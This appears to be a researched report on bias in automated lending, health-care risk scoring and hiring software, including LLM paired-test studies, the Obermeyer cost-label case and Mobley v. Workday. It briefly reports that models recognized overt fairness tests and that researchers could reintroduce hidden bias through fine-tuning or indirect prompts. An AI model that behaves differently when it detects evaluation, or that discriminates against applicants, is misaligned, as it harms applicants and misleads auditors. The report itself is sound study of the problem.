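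Two recent studies that used names as the only sign of race found no clear racial gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For lending, they could rule out a gap of 0.09 points on a five-point rating scale, the size an earlier study had found in charitable aid, but their test of how models rank loan applicants was less precise. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, also treated the names equally.

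The same Llama model did badly when the cue was a neighborhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each with a copy that placed the applicant in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. Only two lines differed, those giving the area's relative income and its minority share. Llama refused the minority-area version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group, by an average of 12 percentage points. In New York, it refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of their copies.

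Three of the four models in that study showed clear gaps, but all four were small and came from model families released in 2024. The files also lacked credit scores, which may have given the neighborhood more weight than it would have in a complete application. None of these studies tested the effect of neighborhood on a large current model, so it is too early to conclude that newer models are free of the problem.

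### What paired tests can establish about a lender

Changing one detail in a loan application and keeping the rest the same is a strong test of whether that detail affects a model's answer, but the result applies only to the model, wording and detail tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A lender that tests only names could therefore miss a problem with addresses.

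The model may also respond differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request was for, the models described openly matched comparisons as fairness tests 89% of the time, but disguised ones only 2% of the time. The disguised comparisons showed no clear racial gap either, which makes it less likely that the result came from models behaving well because they recognized a test.

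Paired tests do not measure disparate impact. A model that gives identical files identical answers will score perfectly on them but still pass on any inequality in the credit scores it receives. When GPT-4 Turbo was not told the borrowers' race, it recommended rates 0.30 points higher for the Black borrowers among the 1,000 approved mortgages. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and loan size relative to value.

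There is little public evidence about how lenders use language models. National Mortgage News reported in its article on the mortgage experiment, *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, that lenders were not then relying on AI for key decisions about new loans. Cook and Kazinnik likewise wrote in 2025 that letting a language model decide directly was not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann explain that these models usually predict less well than established methods on tables of numbers, but that lenders may use them to extract information from documents for another model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI by 2024, and 63% of those used outside suppliers' systems for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't measure how often a language model affects who gets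 a loan.

The experiments are therefore better read as a warning about a possible use than as a measurement of harm to borrowers. Real systems may have more complete files and human reviewers, who could catch a biased recommendation or accept it. *Discrimination by LLMs* found no comparable bias when models summarized text instead of making decisions, which is somewhat reassuring because summarizing is the more common use.

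### Who can change what

Only the laboratory that trains a model controls the text the model first learns from. The laboratory can filter out prejudiced passages, add examples that contradict stereotypes, and fine-tune the model afterwards. Filtering is difficult because, as Cook and Kazinnik point out, a post that expresses prejudice can be hard to distinguish from one that describes experiencing it. The laboratory also cannot test every loan product that other companies will build on its model.

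Lenders often get a laboratory's model through a vendor. The vendor chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, decides which parts of an application the model receives, and switches to new versions. It can therefore remove names, addresses and any mention of race before the model receives the file. In the sample of approved mortgages, withholding race reduced the unexplained rate gap from 0.43 points to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing such details can work better here than it did for the invented lender, whose model had learned from its officers' decisions, but a general model may still associate other details in the file with race.

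If the model's parameters are public, a vendor or bank can also change its internal activity, which only the laboratory could do with a closed model. Cook and Kazinnik identified a pattern in several open models' internal activity that corresponded to race, then added an opposing pattern, called a control vector, while the models ran. This reduced the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by 70% in the best case.

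The lender decides how much weight to give the model's output, where to set the cut-off and whether a person reviews refusals. Federal rules also require it to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested were poor at this. One cited credit history more often for applicants from minority areas, although the files contained no credit history. Agarwal and colleagues leave open who is accountable when a lender relies on an outside model's reasoning. Courts have only begun to consider whether a vendor can be liable, in a case about hiring software.

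### Whether an instruction is enough

The easiest correction a lender can make is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment with "You should use no bias in making this decision" added before each question. In a separate test, they instead told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending law.

| Instruction | Approval gap (points) | Average rate, white | Average rate, Black | Rate gap (points) |
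|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 4.4% | 4.7% | 0.35 |
| Use no bias | None | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.14 |
| Comply with fair-lending law | 2.4 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The first instruction, a single sentence, eliminated the approval gap and about 60% of the interest rate gap. A lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining gap in rates. The legal wording narrowed both gaps partly by making the model stricter with white applicants, and Black applicants were given slightly higher interest rates than with no instruction.

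Other models respond differently. When Agarwal and colleagues told theirs to ignore neighborhood characteristics, Llama's average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6, but the gap of Qwen, a Chinese model, widened slightly. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen to obey the credit-discrimination statute increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. Across the four models, that instruction also caused the uninformative reason "Other" to be given more disproportionately to applicants from minority areas. The researchers did not use the chat formats the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found, outside lending, that none of the instruction methods it tried reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups.

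A model can change while the instruction stays the same. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their test without the instruction three months later, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and its rate gap from 0.35 to 0.44. They could not determine whether the model had changed or its answers had varied by chance. A gap can also reverse direction between versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of résumé screening, found a gender gap of 1.92 points in one direction for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.85 points in the other for GPT-4o mini, and close to zero for GPT-5.4 mini.

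Cook and Kazinnik worry that instructions hide bias without removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann's work gives this some support. Gemma 3 approved applications with both sets of names at equal rates, but its internal activity still differed between them, and artificially strengthening that difference turned almost all of the approvals they tested for applicants with white-sounding names into refusals. They could also bring back a gap in approvals by fine-tuning a tiny part of the model or by giving it instructions that did not mention race. Because they were deliberately searching for ways to create a gap, their results show that someone can undo equal treatment on purpose, but don't show that ordinary use will undo it.

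Hidden bias that never affects a decision does applicants no harm, but a lender cannot be sure it will stay harmless after someone rewrites the prompt or replaces the model. An instruction against bias is worth including in the prompt, but the lender has to test it with its own files, checking interest rates and stated reasons as well as approvals, and repeat the test after each change. Paired tests use invented differences between applicants, so the lender can run them without estimating any real customer's race. The lender depends on the vendor or the laboratory to tell it when the model has changed.

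## Health care: an algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

US hospitals and insurers also buy models from vendors, and one of these has become the standard example of bias that comes from the choice of label. It recommended patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so hospitals rely on algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

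Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance claims behind those scores, and records of how ill the patients turned out to be. Outside researchers seldom get all of this. The auditors of the online lender, for example, had to build a substitute for a model they could not see.

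### Why the developer predicted cost

Hospitals want to enroll the patients who will benefit most, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the program. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developer has to turn "needs" into a number that a model can predict. Insurance claims record the cost of each patient's treatment, which provides such a number. The algorithm used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

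Using cost to stand for illness was normal in the industry, and defensible. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and hospitals run the programs that use these algorithms partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

But spending measures the care people received, which may be less than they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that an average of $1,801 a year less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

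Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the gap must have other causes. Poorer patients may find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work. Earlier research also found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently, for instance in judging how much pain they can tolerate. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

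Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of treatment a year for a white patient who lives near a clinic, and $2,000 for a Black patient who lives far from one. The white patient has four conditions and the Black patient has five. A model that perfectly forecasts spending would predict $12,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second, so if the program has one place, the white patient gets it despite being healthier. The Black patient would need a sixth condition for the two forecasts to be equal. More data would not help, because neither forecast contains an error. A model that perfectly predicted the number of conditions would put the Black patient first.

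### A model that passes one test and fails another

The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of illness, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients. The difference in blood sugar alone was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

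The algorithm's predictions of cost were very nearly calibrated for Black and white patients, but its scores were not calibrated for illness at any level of risk. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only the predictions of cost would have passed the algorithm.

Comparing average spending would have been just as misleading. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more active illnesses, averaging 1.9 compared with 1.2.

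To measure how much the bias affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, replaced the white patient whenever the Black patient was sicker, and stopped when the two were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted result is more useful as a measure of how far the scores were off than as a forecast of what a better model would do. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate, and it never replaced a Black patient with a sicker white one.

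### Changing the label

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained several new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third, changing only the label the models were trained to predict. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions, although neither model used race as an input.

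Unlike the online lender, a hospital can make this correction without using race to score anyone, although it needs data on race to find out that the label is biased. The correction also helps Black patients, but the lender's would have hurt Black applicants.

The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those whom the illness model ranked highest, so a hospital that runs the program to save money could prefer the cost model. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that the programs do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in emergency rooms, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Such a hospital might therefore do better to predict the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, which the program can prevent, than total cost. Illness and cost do not measure how much a patient would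 gain from the program, so a model that ranks people correctly by illness could still miss some of those whom extra nursing would help most.

### What the doctors changed

Doctors received information about every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enroll them, so the algorithm did not make the final decision. Hospitals and vendors often rely on this kind of human review to catch a model's mistakes, and the study shows how much the doctors' review caught. The first row of the table describes the patients actually in the program, 1.3% of the sample, and the other rows describe simulated ways to fill the same number of places.

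| How patients are chosen | Share who are Black | Share of the sample's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors enrolled slightly more Black patients than a random draw at the same scores would have, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Some of the result may reflect eligibility rules, such as those based on which clinic a patient attended, rather than the doctors' judgment. The third row shows an option for hospitals that cannot retrain a vendor's model. A hospital could have kept the vendor's scores and used its own prediction of illness to choose among patients with similar ones.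 That could have raised the Black share to 26.9% and enrolled people with nearly twice as many chronic conditions.

### Who found the bias and who could fix it

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported that the data covered nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients and that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. This replication addresses much of the concern that the study examined a single hospital.

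The manufacturer then helped the researchers look for a better label, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, worked. They settled on a combination of predicted cost and predicted number of active chronic conditions. HealthExec, another trade publication, reported that this reduced bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth reported 86%. A reduction of 84% would leave roughly 7,800 of the 48,772 extra conditions.

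The manufacturer and the hospital could evidently both have found the problem earlier, since the manufacturer had the data to confirm it and the hospital's records supplied the evidence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, suggests how everyone might have missed it. The data scientists may not have realized how strongly unequal access to care affects cost, compliance staff may not have known how to test for that effect, and doctors may have taken a low score to mean that a patient was healthy. This reconstruction is not a finding about the people involved, but it fits a system in which each group had a reason to assume that another had checked.

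Doctors in particular are badly placed to notice such a pattern because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes this point with a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. If hospitals did not notice errors on that scale, they were unlikely to notice that a model that predicted cost well was ranking patients unfairly.

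The study did not name the product or its developer. For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the results, and all declined to comment. The law-review article *Unabashed Bias* (2021) recounts that New York's departments of health and of financial services wrote to the developer about its "flawed algorithm" on the day the study appeared.

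A new label helps patients only if the manufacturer puts it into the product and hospitals install the new version, and there is little public evidence that this happened. In an April 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer still said that many algorithms used for this purpose had "this huge bias". The 84% figure was measured on the manufacturer's data, and the fix's effect on who received extra care is unknown.

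### A federal duty for hospitals

Nobody in this case had a specific legal duty to check the algorithm for bias, but the federal government has since imposed one on the organizations that use such tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024).

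The rule covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use variables that measure race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The deadline was May 1, 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule includes both software and paper tools, such as triage flowcharts, but only where they affect patient care. The rule applies to tools that decide who is eligible for certain care or recommend how to manage a disease, so it should also apply to an algorithm for care management.

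The duty to search for tools fits this case poorly because it depends on a model's inputs. The cost algorithm did not use race, and its bias came from the label. It did use age and sex, so a hospital's search should have found it, but a hospital that then examined only those two variables would have missed the problem. The general ban on discriminating through such tools applies regardless of a model's inputs, but it gives hospitals less guidance about what to look for.

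The rule was still in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those affected. When HHS (2026) announced the ruling to hospitals, it said that "core protections remain in effect".

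Enforcement is much less certain. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned its members that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was reorganizing, which made its intentions hard to judge. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programs. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. A developer that chose cost because the whole industry did almost certainly did not intend to discriminate.

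The effect on Section 1557 is open to dispute. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, written for providers of care to older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But an opinion article, the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, describes Section 1557 as one of several later laws that adopted Title VI's disparate-impact model. A hospital accused of using a biased algorithm could now argue that if Title VI covers only intentional discrimination by race, Section 1557 does too. The duty to make reasonable efforts would remain in the regulation, but a hospital that ignored it would face less legal risk if the harm itself were lawful.

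The July rule also removed a provision that required organizations to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, and another that let them give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they served badly. Neither change prevents a hospital from adopting a better label, because the new model would apply the same rule to patients of every race. In September 2026 HHS announced that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. One case is weak evidence of the department's priorities, but it shows the department applying Section 1557 to admissions, which have little to do with risk scores.

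### Whether hospitals can do the checking

The most useful check in this case is to ask what the model predicts, which requires no statistics. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks whether a model's prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". In NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a report on a talk he gave about health care quality, Obermeyer similarly recommends comparing a model's "ideal target", what it ought to predict, with what it actually predicts. A hospital could ask a vendor about the target before buying a model. If the vendor answered "total cost", that would not prove the model was biased, but the hospital would know which comparison to make.

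*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results. Two hospitals could therefore each make what it considers a reasonable effort to test the same product, one against cost and the other against illness, and reach opposite conclusions.

The amount of data required may be a smaller obstacle. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn each label for different groups. The researchers applied it to the same cost problem and found that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. But they already knew which label was suspect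 and had the alternatives in their data. A hospital that has only a vendor's score and its own billing records would first have to assemble the diagnoses.

In June 2026, after HHS had invited comments on AI, its officials said that the health sector wanted support with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). The 2024 rule makes each hospital responsible for the tools it uses, so hospitals that buy the same product must each repeat much the same investigation. The manufacturer could test the label once, on millions of patients, and correct it for all those hospitals.

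## Hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

Hiring software usually learns from an employer's earlier choices. The developer labels old résumés by outcome, such as whether the company hired the person, so the labels can be biased in the same way as the invented lender's.

In 2014, Amazon engineers began building an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. They trained it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, and graduates of certain women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties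 Union, Goodman writes that a program that looks for résumés like those it was trained on is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the program to treat those terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had abandoned the program because it couldn't be sure the program wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Neutralizing a word fails for the same reason as deleting a column, since other words on a résumé also correlate with sex. Amazon was the developer, the employer and the owner of the records, so it could drop the tool without asking anyone. Most employers, however, buy their software from a vendor, and a lawsuit in California is testing whether the vendor is liable if the software discriminates.

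### Mobley's claims

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a US vendor, and that all of them turned him down. One job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Another employer's rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

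Mobley's complaint describes two ways past decisions could enter the software. It alleges that the algorithms train only on an employer's current staff, and that one tool can detect that an employer disfavors a protected group and then recommend fewer people from that group. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' products. The complaint also alleges that software can infer race and age from résumé details such as college and graduation year.

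No court has found Workday's software biased or established what data it learned from. The rulings so far have mainly been about which claims may proceed, on the assumption that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

Mobley's rejections are weak evidence of bias by themselves. If each application gave a qualified applicant an independent 5% chance of an interview, about 0.6% of such applicants would be rejected 100 times in a row. With a 2% chance, 13% would be. But a plaintiff needs only a plausible claim at this stage, and the court also considered what time of day some rejections arrived and the variety of employers that sent them.

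### The agency argument

On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue. The federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Several appeals courts had held that an outside company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it functions that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring and firing. In one of those cases, an employer had delegated its retirement benefits to an outside administrator, which calculated them in a way that paid women less. Lin reasoned that the administrator should not be able to escape liability by instead selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

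According to the complaint, Workday's customers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them toward an interview. Lin found that enough to treat Workday as their agent for now. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because the law defines an agency as a business that finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is different from intending it.

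To show why the law needs to reach vendors, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable if the employer didn't know. The example is a persuasive argument for vendor liability when discrimination is intentional, but it is less persuasive for the disparate impact claims that survived, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does. For those claims, the advantage of suing the vendor is mostly practical, since Mobley can bring one case about a shared tool instead of more than 100 about single vacancies.

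Control is a harder problem for the theory, because an agent ordinarily acts under the control of the party that appoints it, and Lin stressed that employers allegedly did not control Workday's tools tightly. She made this point to distinguish the case from an earlier one in which an appeals court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, a law-review essay that defends the ruling, answers that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, whether or not it uses that right. Employers can switch off Workday's features, reconfigure them, overrule a result or end the contract. This is a fair reading of agency law, but customers have similar powers over nearly all software, so Workday must differ from other sellers in the kind of work that employers hand over.

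The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, supported Mobley in a brief to the court (EEOC, 2024). It later deleted its guidance on bias in hiring algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Chang argues that this does not weaken the agency theory, which rests on the statutes' wording. Disparate impact is also more secure here than in credit, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, and an agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation.

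### Which sellers the theory would reach

Lin gave a spreadsheet and an email program as examples of software that would not make its seller an agent. Chang extends the distinction to other products.

| What the vendor supplies | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that an employer uses to remove everyone over 40 | No (Lin) |
| An email program that sends rejections | No (Lin) |
| A database of candidates without scores or filters | No (Chang) |
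| A model published for anyone to run, which an employer installs itself | No (Chang) |
| Software that rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them | Yes (Lin, Chang) |
| Recommendations that a recruiter can override | Depends on how recruiters use them (Chang) |

The last row probably covers much of the market. Suppose two employers use the same tool, which rates 700 of 1,000 applicants "low". Recruiters at the first employer read all 1,000 applications and often interview people with low ratings. Recruiters at the second read only the other 300. Under Chang's test, the vendor is an agent of the second employer but perhaps not of the first. Its liability would then depend on how each employer's recruiters use the ratings, which the vendor does not control and may not know about.

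*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that a fast rejection may simply mean the software was applying an employer's own minimum requirements, such as a license or a degree. The software would then be closer to Lin's spreadsheet, and a rejection at 1:50 a.m. would show only that the process was automatic.

Chang also notes that applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026 relied on consumer-reporting laws instead of the agency theory. Eightfold's product makes recommendations to recruiters, so its role in the decision is harder to prove.

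### The age claim and the later rulings

On May 16, 2025, the court let Mobley notify other people over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied through Workday's platform on or after September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that the plaintiffs had described a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that they all shared the question of whether it disadvantages older people.

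This step has a low standard, and its only consequence is that the court sends people a notice. In July 2025 Lin added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

Workday then argued that the age-discrimination act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken that view. Lin rejected it on March 6, 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Workday's point that Congress had tried and failed to amend the act to cover applicants did not persuade her. She also dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks commentators exaggerated the order, which changed little in the case. But if Lin had accepted Workday's argument, the age claim would have ended. In July she refused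 to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs proceed under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there. This could help applicants who live outside California. Lin also revived the disability claim, HR Dive reported, after the plaintiff linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. In October 2025, California had adopted regulations that define an employer's agent to include someone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system.

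### Workday's defense

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent larger classes of applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group so that each person would have to sue separately. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

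Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each of Workday's more than 11,500 customers chooses which features to use and how to configure them. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to examine agency job by job. It adds that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert lacked the data to analyze age and gave no opinion on causation.

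Workday's point about different products is serious, because a finding that one feature is biased cannot help someone who was scored only by another feature that is not. Chang's test for recommendations also gives Workday some support, since the test depends on how recruiters at each employer behave.

Workday also argues that outcomes were the same whether or not an employer had enabled a disputed feature, but its evidence for this is weak. It relies on statements in which the plaintiffs describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one and from nearly 500 that had not. People who joined the lawsuit because they kept being turned down would describe rejections from both groups even if, say, employers with the feature rejected 95% of older applicants and the others rejected 80%. Testing whether a feature matters would require comparing how often older and younger applicants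 advanced with and without it, including those who got interviews.

### Who has reason to test, and who has the data

Whether vendors are liable affects who will pay to look for bias. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same tool, a flaw in it will cost each of them an average of $2,000 in claims, and finding and fixing the flaw would cost $500,000. No employer would spend that much to avoid a $2,000 loss, although together they stand to lose $2 million. A vendor liable for the whole $2 million would have good reason to pay, and only the vendor can retrain the model.

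Contracts can reverse this. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If employers promise to cover the vendor, they pay for judgments against it, and the vendor has less reason to test. If the vendor promises to cover employers, it has a reason to test even if no court calls it an agent. Chang says that Workday already negotiates such clauses with its customers and considers them the proper way to divide the risk. This works better for a large employer with lawyers than for a small one that must accept a standard contract. Colorado has banned certain indemnity terms. Whatever the contract says, applicants can still sue whomever the law makes liable. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

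The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for their own bias test. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. As Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found that Workday had no legal right to obtain those records on demand. Yet some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to reach an agreement.

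She also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests, even though Workday had said publicly that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing for this reason. Privilege may encourage testing, because a company that expects to hand its results to opponents has a reason not to test. But it also lets a vendor find a disparity without telling applicants or the employers that use the tool. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

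Even complete application files might not be enough to test for age bias, because the data that Workday and its customers have produced so far do not include applicants' ages. A tester could estimate ages from graduation years, much as lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses, but would underestimate the ages of people who graduated later in life.

### New York City's audit law

New York City makes the employer responsible for testing. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, comparing each group's rate with the highest group's rate. The audit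 does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested the age claim against Workday.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore have a good ratio in its audit and a much worse one among the people it interviews.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists decisions enough to count. An outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that does not use such a tool. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers'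 discretion may explain this, since an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that the law's vague definitions left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what it meant in practice, and that auditors struggled to get data. An employer may lack enough records, so the city's rules allow audits that pool data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool and have the same number of applicants from each group. The tool selects 50% of group A at both employers, but 25% of group B at the first and 55% at the second. The pooled ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, although the ratio at the first employer is 0.5.

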